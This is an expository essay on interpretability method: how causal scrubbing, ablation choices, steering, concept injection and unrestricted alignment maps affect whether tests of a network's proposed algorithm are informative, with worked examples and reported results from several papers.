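In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, an early attempt to build a complete test out of values from actual inputs. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the output unchanged, whereas interchange interventions are often expected to change it. If the algorithm treats two inputs as equivalent at some point, the network's activations for them at that point should be interchangeable.

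Suppose each input is a list of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether at least one of them does. The third number and another part, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). D should be true.
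2. Choose at random another input on which D is true, say (8, 0, 4). On this input A is true and B is false.
3. To get an activation for A, choose at random an input whose first number exceeds 3. For B, choose one whose second number does not. For C, choose any input.
4. Within A, keep only the first number of the chosen input and take the other two from a random input. Do the corresponding thing within B.
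5. Compute D and the output from these pieces, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average loss with the original model's.

Redwood Research reported results on a scale where 100% is the loss of the original model and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct labels. They tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of performance, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%. A simple account of induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, recovered 35%. This rose to 86% after the researchers allowed for several more routes of information.

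These tests use values from actual inputs, but they do not keep the model's complete state natural. The test of the most detailed hypothesis about the bracket model combined values from up to 51 inputs in a single run. When a reader suggested also testing replacements that should change the output, a Redwood Research researcher replied that this might take the model so far from its usual distribution that a correct explanation would fail the test.

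Causal scrubbing is now mostly of historical interest. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that it had seen little follow-up, partly because it was awkward to implement and partly because it made people's explanations look bad. He also admitted that he had wrongly thought he knew what the percentages meant. Other researchers used the method on small models, and its argument about ablation has remained relevant longer than the algorithm itself.

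### Zero, mean and resampled values

Ablating a component means replacing its activation to see whether the network needs it. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its activation on another input, which Redwood Research call resampling. The choice of method should depend on what "not needed" means. If it meant that the network never reads the activation, replacing the activation with an enormous number would change nothing, a test that hardly any component passes.

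Redwood Research propose a more useful claim, that the component's activation carries no information that matters for the task, even though the network may need it to look normal. Resampling tests this directly because, over many runs, the component takes the same values as often as usual, but independently of the current input. Replacing the activation with zero or its mean also removes the information, but it changes the distribution of activations too, so a drop in performance could come from either the lost information or the changed distribution.

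The mean of a component's values can be a value that no input produces. One example is the average class-A state in the network of Grant and colleagues, which the network does not classify as class A. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes how mean ablation, which replaces a component's value with its mean, can distort a measurement. Suppose a model that predicts a number gives larger answers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the model already predicts too high, and harmful on data where it predicts too low.

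Setting a component to zero can hide its importance. The appendix describes a hypothetical model with three modules, trained with dropout, a technique that randomly sets activations to zero during training. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2. If dropout removes module 2, module 3 takes over and does almost as well. A researcher who sets module 2 to zero therefore activates module 3, sees performance barely drop, and concludes that module 2 does nothing. If the researcher instead gives module 2 a resampled value, module 3 stays off, module 2 supplies wrong information, and performance falls. The model encountered zeros throughout training, but no input sets module 2 to zero in ordinary use, so setting it to zero measures the backup instead of the normal computation.

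A contributor to the discussion *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation* objects that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output. The bias is clearest when the replacement comes from a matched prompt with a different answer, because the new activation then favours that answer rather than only removing information. The same contributor suggests that zero is the right value for learning how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes another alternative, a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss. Like the mean, this constant carries no information about the current input and may not be a value that any input produces.

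### Ablation practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one ablation method. Much of the recent work concerns circuits, small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI isolated circuits by fixing everything else at its mean over the pretraining data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats the main experiments with means. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses activations from altered prompts as replacement values throughout.

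The choice of replacement values can decide whether a circuit appears to work. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a test that keeps only the circuit and replaces everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros scored higher because they also deleted components that push against the answer, which is unrelated to the circuit's quality. This supports Redwood Research's criticism of zero ablation, though the 3% score is also hard to interpret because nearly the whole model runs on activations from other inputs.

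A circuit that works with resampled values can also fail with mean values. In *Circuit Condensation*, two circuits for completing documentation in code scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while a third, in a different model, scored 0.92. The paper therefore does not claim that its circuits work when everything else is set to zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that resampling also produced an artefact on one of its tasks.

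Some findings change little with the choice of replacement values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks candidate backup components in the language model GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whether it ablated components with zeros, means, resampled values or random noise. Ablating one component at a time, a simpler procedure, scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means.

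Other researchers use steering vectors and noise as well as copied activations, then check how far the resulting activations are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is one example.

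## The case for allowing arbitrary hidden-state settings

The same weights that turn ordinary inputs into answers also determine how a network responds to hidden-state values that no input produces. Supporters of arbitrary settings can therefore argue that an algorithm that correctly describes what those weights do should predict this response too, even if others treat it as a side effect of training. An algorithm that fails to predict it may still give the right answers on inputs, but we have less reason to think it captures how the network gets them.

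### What a claim about a mechanism covers

In a causal model, the rule for a variable gives a result for every combination of values that its parents can take, including combinations that never occur. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a view from the philosophy of science about what such models are for, without defending it. On this view, explaining an outcome involves finding what made a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and allowing some control over the outcome. One such question is what the network would do if a particular unit were at 3, which has a definite answer even if no input sets the unit to 3. Strong abstraction, which allows every intervention on the algorithm, comes closest to requiring that the algorithm give correct answers to all such questions.

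Defenders of restricted tests accept part of this reasoning. They allow the recombined state (0.45, 0.50) in the conjunction network, although no input produces it, because a hypothesis about two separate parts should hold for any combination of their values. If the hypothesis covers combinations that never occur, it isn't obvious why it should exclude individual values that never occur. Even if such a value has no meaning, as defenders argue, the later layers still compute something from it.

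Some claims are also hard to check without setting the hidden state to unfamiliar values. For example, a researcher who believes that a certain direction in the hidden state has no effect on the output can test this directly by moving the hidden state along that direction and checking whether the output changes. Grant and colleagues, who mostly warn about unnatural states, accept that a researcher may want to create them for this purpose.

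### A network that copies a bit on every tested input

The following network is a constructed example. Its early layers compute a single number h, and its last layer computes

output = h + 10·ReLU(h − 2),

where ReLU(z) is max(0, z). On every tested input, h is 0 or 1. The hypothesis is that the network copies the bit h to its output.

This hypothesis passes every input-restricted test because an interchange intervention can only set h to 0 or 1, where the ReLU term is zero and the output equals the value from the source. The recursive clause adds no further values, so the IIA is 100% however many pairs we test. But if we set h to 3, the output is 3 + 10·1 = 13.

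Whether the 13 counts against the hypothesis depends partly on which values of h the early layers can produce. Suppose h counts how often a certain word occurs in a text, and the tested texts contain the word at most once. A text with three occurrences then gives 13 without any intervention. By setting h to 3, the researcher would have found this problem before anyone thought of such a text.

If the early layers cap the count at 1, no text can produce a 3, and the ReLU term is like a branch of a program that no input reaches. We can ignore the term when predicting the network's answers, but it matters to an engineer who plans to remove the cap or retrain the early layers. Setting h to 3 gives 13 with or without the cap, so the intervention alone can't show whether the problem will ever arise in use.

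The verdict also depends on how we read the output. If the claim is that the output equals h for all values of h, the output of 13 refutes it. But if we read h and the output each as 1 when it is at least 0.5 and as 0 otherwise, the algorithm is correct for every real value of h, including 3, because the output is at least 0.5 exactly when h is. Someone who only checks whether the output is at least 0.5 can therefore ignore the ReLU term, but someone who adds the output to other numbers has to account for it.

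### When the set of inputs grows

A restricted test depends on a set of inputs, and that set may grow. Users type things the researcher did not anticipate, rare cases eventually turn up, and an attacker may search for inputs that put the network into unusual states. An algorithm that passed the test on the original set may fail on the larger one.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often this happens with circuits in small image classifiers. A standard search removes components one at a time and keeps a removal if the remaining circuit still matches the full network on sampled images. They then checked whether each circuit also matched on every image in a small continuous region around the samples. To do this, they joined a copy of the circuit to the full network, gave both the same input, and used a verification program to bound the difference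 between the two outputs.

In a second experiment, they varied the values that replace the missing components. They used zeros or means as replacements to find circuits, then checked whether the circuits still matched when the replacements could be any values the network produces on images in a continuous region. The table gives the percentage of circuits that passed.

| Images | Found on sampled images, checked on a region of images | Found with zeros, checked on a region of replacements | Found with means, checked on a region of replacements |
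|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5 | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2 | 58.0 | 55.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6 | 38.0 | 40.5 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5 | 57.1 | 63.3 |

When Hadad and colleagues instead used the verification program at every step of the search, all the resulting circuits passed and were of similar size. The earlier figures show that agreement on a sample often doesn't extend even to nearby inputs. They don't measure how often a circuit would be wrong on a typical image, because a single point in the region is enough to fail a circuit.

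This result supports testing more inputs, but it doesn't by itself support setting hidden states to arbitrary values, because all the replacement values in the second check come from images in the region. No input to the capped network above gives h = 3. The argument from changed inputs therefore justifies arbitrary values only as a precaution, when nobody knows which hidden states future inputs will produce. Someone who wants the algorithm to hold at h = 3 in the capped network has to rely on the argument from mechanism.

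### The LessWrong puzzle

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a case where an explanation passes a restricted test but gives the wrong cause. The network has two inputs, X1 and X2, and an output, X5. A hidden variable, X3, copies X1, and X5 copies X3. Neither X2 nor a second hidden variable, X4, affects the output. The only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

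The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines Y3. Y1 corresponds to X2, Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5. The test covers both allowed inputs, with and without interventions on Y2. For example, if the input is (0, 0) and we set X3 to 1, the network outputs 1. In the algorithm, Y1 is 0 and we set Y2 to 1, so Y3 is also 1. The two agree in every other tested case, so the algorithm counts as a valid abstraction. Yet it suggests that X2 causes the output, when X2 has no effect. On the excluded input (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 but the network outputs 1.

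The author holds that similar definitions, including one by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, have the same problem. The author argues that it isn't enough for the two models to agree on all the allowed inputs, because interpretability aims to find out how a network computes its outputs, and this knowledge should allow predictions about new inputs. If we learn that a network adds two numbers, for instance, we can predict its answer for any pair.

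One commenter responded that an abstraction can always fail on some further input, because for any finite set of inputs we can construct a network that behaves as before on all of them and differently on one more. The author agreed, offered a simpler construction, and said the result was unsurprising. The threshold network above is an example, since it matches a pure copying network up to 2 and differs above that. In the author's view, the puzzle is instead that the algorithm misdescribes the mechanism even on the inputs where its predictions are right.

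Another commenter suggested accepting explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs if they explicitly state the condition, which in this example is that X1 equals X2. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one. This seems right for the example, because the network has no path from X2 to the output even when the condition holds.

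The puzzle supports arbitrary hidden values less than it first appears to. Setting X3 or X4 to other values would not expose the error, because the output follows X3 just as it does in the algorithm. To expose it, the experimenter has to change X1 without changing X2, which means running an input from outside the allowed set. Strong abstraction catches the error only because it also covers interventions on the input variables.

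The commenter's construction also applies to tests with arbitrary values. For any finite list of tested hidden states, some network matches the algorithm on all of them and differs from it elsewhere. Trying more values makes such a difference easier to detect, but ruling it out requires a proof or an assumption about what the network does between the tested points.

### Steering and scaling

Many researchers already set hidden states to values that no input produces. The most common method is steering, which adds a fixed vector to a language model's hidden state while the model runs. Researchers often derive the vector from a difference between averages, as in mean-difference patching.

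Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could produce the activations that steering creates. They proved that, with probability 1, none can. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations that prompts produce are isolated points or at least a countable set in a continuous space.
2. Take one prompt with steering and another without it. The squared distance between their activations is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a type that mathematicians call real-analytic.
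3. A function of this type is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. Mishra and colleagues find weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility.
4. Training from random initial weights for a finite number of steps does not create exact matches, by an extension of an earlier result.

They also show that a vector chosen to make the activations at one position match those of another prompt will almost surely not make them match at the next position.

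The theorem is about exact equality, so it applies even to a steering vector too small to change any output. The experiments are more informative about distance. Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activations match, and moves on to the next position. On three small models, it recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. It failed at the first token on every steered example, and the steered activations were far from those of any token. When the researchers took the nearest tokens anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

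Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering shows what someone with access to a model's activations can make it do, which differs from what a prompt can make it do. This is a reason not to substitute steering for testing unusual prompts. But if a company deploys a model with a steering vector switched on, steered states are the model's normal states. An algorithm that holds only for unsteered states would not describe the deployed model.

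Steering can also have effects that the experimenter did not intend. In an example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's predictions of numbers initially follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the aim is to move the mean to 500. Moving the hidden state in a straight line towards the states for 700 achieves this, but it also makes the predictions much more spread out, which an experimenter who recorded only the mean would miss. Following the curved path through the model's natural states moves the mean and roughly preserves the spread.

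Choosing the size of the vector is also difficult. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the vector has to be large enough to overcome the model's usual tendency but small enough to avoid incoherent output, and that the right size may vary between prompts.

Researchers also scale features, which are directions in the hidden state that they associate with particular concepts. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. In the threshold network, multiplying h = 1 by 15 gives an output of 15 + 10·13 = 145. Someone who saw only this result could conclude that h affects the output far more strongly than it does on any tested input.

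### What zeros reveal about register tokens

Zero ablation can measure something different from replacement with natural values. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting the output of an attention head, a component of a transformer, into its average and its variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes both. The paper therefore treats a large effect from zero ablation as evidence that the model depends on the head when the alternative is removing its output completely. It does not claim that the effect measures the head's normal contribution.

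*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares the two kinds of replacement in image models. These models represent an image by one token that summarises it and a grid of tokens for its patches. Some also have four register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and learn to hold global information. The researchers replaced the register activations after every block with zeros, with averages over many images, with random noise of matching mean and variance, or with the registers of other images. The results for the smaller version of DINOv3 were as follows.

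| Register activations | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Averages | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Random noise | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| From other images | 62.0 | 78.6 |

The other replacements also remove the registers' information about the image, but they barely reduce accuracy. Testing only zeros would have suggested that the model can't do without that information. The tasks were sensitive to at least one other replacement, since replacing the summary token with an average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the model needs plausible values in the registers but not the values for the particular image, at least in the tasks they tested.

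They present this as a warning about zero ablation, which is clearly misleading as a measure of image-specific content. But a researcher who had only swapped registers between images might have concluded that the registers don't matter at all, and zeroing them shows that they do. The two interventions correctly measure different things, so we need both to describe what the registers contribute.

Probably no image produces the averages or the random noise either, yet they gave the same results as registers from real images. So whether an input produces a value is a poor guide to whether the value will disrupt the network. In this experiment, disruption depended on whether the value resembled ordinary ones. The choice of replacement can also matter less when researchers remove only a few components that the model needs. In one such test in *Through the Looking Glass*, results with zeros, means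 and resampled values differed by at most seven percentage points.

### Injecting a concept that is not in the text

Some experiments require a hidden state that the input would not normally produce. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether language models can report on their own internal states. If the word "ocean" appears in a prompt, a model that reports thinking about the ocean may only be repeating the prompt. Lindsey therefore added a vector for a concept that the text did not mention to the model's activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

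At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also asked the model unrelated questions to check whether the vectors simply made it more likely to answer yes. At the same strength, they did not increase the number of yes answers. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

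The experiment needs a complete hidden state that no input produces, but it may not need an arbitrary value for each part, since copying an activation from a prompt about the ocean would also separate the hidden state from the text. Lindsey acknowledges that the method puts models in an unnatural setting and that it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary use.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the effect in models with public weights. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress a second group of features, which otherwise make the model say it has detected nothing. The circuit is absent from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

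Researchers found this circuit by writing unusual values into the network, and a rule against such values would have made it harder to discover. A defender of restricted tests could object that the circuit may have some other function on ordinary inputs, or none, and that the injections only show how it reacts to being disturbed. That is a fair objection to calling the circuit a mechanism for introspection, but the circuit still exists in the trained weights.

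### The costs of allowing every value

A single activation can take uncountably many values, and a hidden state has many activations. Even with only three values for each of 1,000 units, there are about 10^477 combinations, so any experiment will leave almost all of them untested. Experimenters also have no obvious way to choose a fair sample, whereas for a restricted test they can at least draw inputs from the data the network is supposed to handle.

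Proof can replace sampling in small networks, but it is slow. In experiments by Hadad and colleagues, finding a certified circuit took between about 3 and 90 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, while the standard methods took less than a second. The networks were small image classifiers, and the proofs covered only regions around particular images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle the largest models.

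Even with unlimited computing power, an algorithm can be correct about everything a network normally does and still fail on states that never occur. The algorithm for the hand-built equality network, for example, fails at (0.001, 0). Scientists usually tolerate such failures. The force in a spring is proportional to how far we stretch it, and nobody rejects this law because it fails for a spring pulled straight.

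Literally requiring agreement at every value would also rule out almost any algorithm for a network that runs on a real computer. In a common 16-bit number format, the largest finite number is 65,504. If we set h to 60,000 in the threshold network, the output should be 659,980, which the format can only record as infinity. A network that only doubled its input would fail at the same value.

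## The case for limiting the alignment map

The first two positions concern the values an experimenter may write into a network. According to a third, no rule about these values can make the test trustworthy if the alignment map is unrestricted. Distributed alignment search looks for a map that makes the interventions succeed. If the map only has to be invertible, the search may find one even for a network that works nothing like the algorithm.

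Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an input-restricted abstraction of any network that solves it. Under those assumptions, passing the test for input-restricted abstraction would not be evidence for one such algorithm over another.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that a suitable alignment map exists if the following conditions hold:

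1. **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images, but not of inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
2. **No lost information.** Every layer is one-to-one, so different inputs always lead to different hidden states.
3. **Reachable answers.** At every layer, and for each possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer a strictly higher probability than any other.
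4. **Enough room.** Each variable of the algorithm can have a coordinate of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
5. **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network arrives at its answers, and most are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in a language model because its hidden vector has far fewer dimensions than the tens of thousands of tokens it chooses among, so it may be unable to rank some tokens first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

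### The proof for four inputs

The idea of the proof already works for the first conjunction network, which has four inputs and two hidden units and answers True when the units add up to more than 1. Consider an algorithm that gives the right answers in a roundabout way:

- V = [x1 ≠ x2]
- output = x1 and not V

Nothing in the network compares the two inputs. If unit 1 is aligned with V, the network still gives the output the algorithm predicts in 13 of the 16 interchange interventions. The other three are the only cases where the algorithm predicts True and the source differs from the base.

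We can raise the score to 16 out of 16 by choosing a different map φ:

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 4, and let φ send the natural state of input 1 to the code (1, 1), that of input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate alone now identifies the input.
2. Assign the first coordinate to V and leave the second unassigned. Copying the first coordinate from source i into a run on base j gives the code (i, j). There are 16 such codes, of which 4 belong to natural states and 12 are new.
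3. For each new code, work out what the algorithm predicts when V comes from input i and x1 comes from input j.
4. Let the inverse of φ send each new code to any unused hidden state that gives this output.

The table shows the predictions. Natural codes are in bold.

| Source of V | Base 1 (True, True) | Base 2 (True, False) | Base 3 (False, True) | Base 4 (False, False) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, V = 0 | **True** | True | False | False |
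| 2, V = 1 | False | **False** | False | False |
| 3, V = 1 | False | False | **False** | False |
| 4, V = 0 | True | True | False | **False** |

We can assign the three new codes marked True to the hidden states (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), whose sums exceed 1, and the nine new codes marked False to (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and so on down to (−9, 0). Since this fixes φ at only 16 points, we can extend it to an invertible function on all hidden states.

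The algorithm now passes every test, although the network's weights have not changed. The map effectively contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network supplies only hidden states for each answer. The same method would work for any other algorithm that computes conjunction through one intermediate variable.

The chosen states don't have to be extreme. We could send the True codes to (0.501, 0.55), (0.502, 0.55) and (0.503, 0.55), right next to the natural state (0.50, 0.55), and the False codes to points around (0, 0). Requiring edited states to lie close to natural ones would not exclude this map. We could exclude all 12 new codes by requiring the complete state to be natural, but then the only interventions left would be those that copy an input into itself.

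### From four inputs to a whole network

The general proof has to handle infinitely many inputs, several layers and algorithms with many variables. Sutter and colleagues build the map one layer at a time, starting from the input. At each layer that holds some of the algorithm's variables, the construction runs as follows:

1. List all the hidden states that can reach this layer, from ordinary runs or from runs with interventions at earlier layers. Give each a code that differs from every other code in every coordinate. This is possible because the list is countable, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values.
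2. Define how to read each variable from its coordinate. One coordinate identifies the complete hidden state. Because no layer loses information, it also identifies what happened in earlier layers, which is enough to calculate the variable.
3. Consider the codes that interventions at this layer create by mixing coordinates from different runs. The assigned coordinates identify the sources, and the unassigned ones still identify the base run. Together they determine the output that the algorithm predicts.
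4. Match each mixed code with an unused hidden state from which the rest of the network gives this output. One such state exists by the third assumption. Because the network is continuous, a small region around that state gives the same answer, so there are uncountably many to choose from.
5. Extend the map to all remaining hidden states and go on to the next layer.

The assumption that the network solves the task supplies the starting point, since the algorithm and the network must already agree when nobody intervenes.

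### Where the restriction on interventions enters

Steps 1 and 4 both depend on counting. If there are countably many inputs, there are also countably many input-restricted interventions, even with the recursive clause. These interventions can use only countably many hidden states, so many unused states remain available. When Sutter and colleagues call the "unrestricted" notion of causal abstraction trivial, "unrestricted" refers to the alignment map. Their theorem uses only input-restricted interventions.

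The proof leaves open whether allowing arbitrary interventions would make the test informative again. Arbitrary interventions create uncountably many codes, so the counting argument fails as written, but its conclusion may still hold. In the four-input example, suppose the experimenter may write any real number into the first coordinate. This gives uncountably many codes, but there are also uncountably many hidden states for each answer, so an invertible map that matches them correctly still exists. The example doesn't cover the further interventions that strong abstraction allows, including some on the unassigned coordinate.

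Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network has finitely many hidden states and the proof doesn't strictly apply. In practice, though, sixteen units with 16 bits each have 2^256 possible settings, or about 10^77, and even a test with a million interventions uses almost none of them.

### What a search finds in small networks

Proving that the map exists doesn't show whether anyone could find it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues ran the search with three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the units as they are, and the search looks for the best groups of them. The second is an orthogonal matrix, as in the original method. The third is a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated non-linear functions but still has an exact inverse.

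With linear maps, scores on the hierarchical equality task dropped in the third layer, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, the algorithm that computes B1 and B2 scored close to 100% in every layer. A researcher who used the drop to locate B1 and B2 would therefore be relying on a property of linear maps as well as of the network. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

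Sutter and colleagues then trained networks to follow a known algorithm. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs does. The first algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers True if either check succeeds. The second algorithm checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third pair does, and answers True if both checks succeed. One network was trained to carry the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored close to 100% in that layer and the second about 75%. For a network trained on the second algorithm, the second scored close to 100% and the first about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks.

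This is the most direct evidence for limiting the map, because the researchers knew which algorithm they had trained into each network. A network trained to implement one algorithm could also compute the other's variables. But when both algorithms score nearly perfectly, the scores give no reason to prefer the one the researchers trained into the network.

The algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50% in the equality network with all three kinds of map, which seems to contradict the theorem. The hidden states did contain the necessary information, since 1,280,000 random inputs all produced different hidden states. With 1,000 training examples, the reversible network reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 it could not exceed 55% even on its training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the reversible network was too small to represent the complicated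 map that exists according to the theorem.

The distances between hidden states suggest why this map is so hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both B1 and B2 were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed were about 0.015 apart. The network had pushed together inputs that it could treat alike, and a map has to separate them again to recover the first object.

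### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models on indirect object identification. Pythia is a family of public language models with versions saved throughout training. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. It outputs the second name if so and the first name otherwise.

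With non-linear maps, this algorithm reached perfect or near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, though less accurately than with the random models. They suggest that small models may saturate late in training, which makes the information in their hidden states harder to reach.

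These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. IIA measures outputs only after an intervention, so a map can score well by moving hidden states to ones that produce the right name, even if the model rarely produces that name without intervention. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was near-perfect at every stage, including before training, so it did not show when the model learned the task.

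Linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely and approached 100% only once training was complete. This makes them seem like the better tool, and Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too may partly learn the task.

The search is not completely reliable. The researchers checked five more versions of the largest model, trained from different random starting points. One version never learned the task, and the search found no good map for another. They attributed the second failure to poor training of the map.

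### Allowing only linear maps

Any limit on the alignment map must require more than invertibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an invertible change of variables turns a causal model into an equivalent one, and that abstractions carry over between the two. The theory therefore allows an invertible map that contains a table of answers, just as it allows a rotation.

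The most common limit is to allow only linear maps, which is enough to exclude the false algorithm in the four-input example. The hidden state for (True, True) is the sum of those for (True, False) and (False, True), and the hidden state for (False, False) is zero. With (True, False) as the base, the units add up to 0.50. The algorithm predicts True when V is copied from (True, True) or (False, False), so each of these copies must raise the sum by more than 0.50. Under any invertible linear map, copying V from (False, True) changes the sum by the total of those two changes. The sum therefore rises by more than 1 and the network answers True, but the algorithm predicts False.

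The algorithm that stores each input separately does pass with a linear map, because an invertible matrix can recover the two inputs, as in the rotated conjunction network. Requiring the map to be linear therefore distinguishes two algorithms that look the same when any map is allowed.

This works because the network happens to store its inputs linearly. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks in general store information in linear subspaces (directions, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts). Much interpretability research depends on this assumption. *Arithmetic in the Wild* points out that three standard tools, principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and the rotation version of distributed alignment search, all produce features whose values come from projecting a hidden state onto a line.

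Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful work using linear maps on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax. They note that all of it assumes linear maps can find the relevant structure if it is present, so these successes can't show how much linear maps have missed. A separate argument for the limit comes from neuroscience. If a linear function can extract some information, later parts of the system can probably use it easily. The limit therefore reflects what the network itself could do, as well as being convenient for the researcher.

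Some networks are known to store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. When the same symbol appeared twice, the vectors for both positions lay on the same line, so no linear map could give each position its own subspace. In larger language models, researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. These arrangements are curved but can still lie within linear subspaces of several dimensions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly.

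A negative result with linear maps is hard to interpret because the variable may be absent or stored nonlinearly. A positive result isn't conclusive either, since *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also find spurious features. Using linear maps to test whether representations are linear is also circular.

### Limiting complexity in other ways

Researchers could penalise complicated alignment maps instead of excluding all non-linear ones. They had the same debate about probes, the classifiers that read a variable from a hidden state, because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy together with complexity, and preferring probes with a short description. None became the accepted answer. Nobody has a principled way to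 decide how much extra IIA would justify a more complicated alignment map. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to expect linear features.

Another option is to limit how much a map can stretch. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that never make a vector longer, in either direction. A limit like this would rule out maps that magnify tiny differences, such as the gaps of 0.0003 in the equality network. It might also hide a variable that the network uses but represents with only small differences.

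The temptation to use flexible maps can be strong, as a competition for interpretability methods shows. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a team that added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. The table gives average IIA across layers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the variables are facts about a city.

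| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| With a simple non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| With a small neural network as well | 83 | 70 | 72 |

The simple non-linear step made no real difference for the carry digit in addition, scoring 53 against 54 for the original. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods could find features that are not in the model, and they call for further controls. The scores alone don't show whether the gains are genuine. The small network did no better than the simple step. This is mildly reassuring, because a map that merely learned the answers should benefit from more capacity. The team also used the small network only while training the map, so part of the gain may come from better training.

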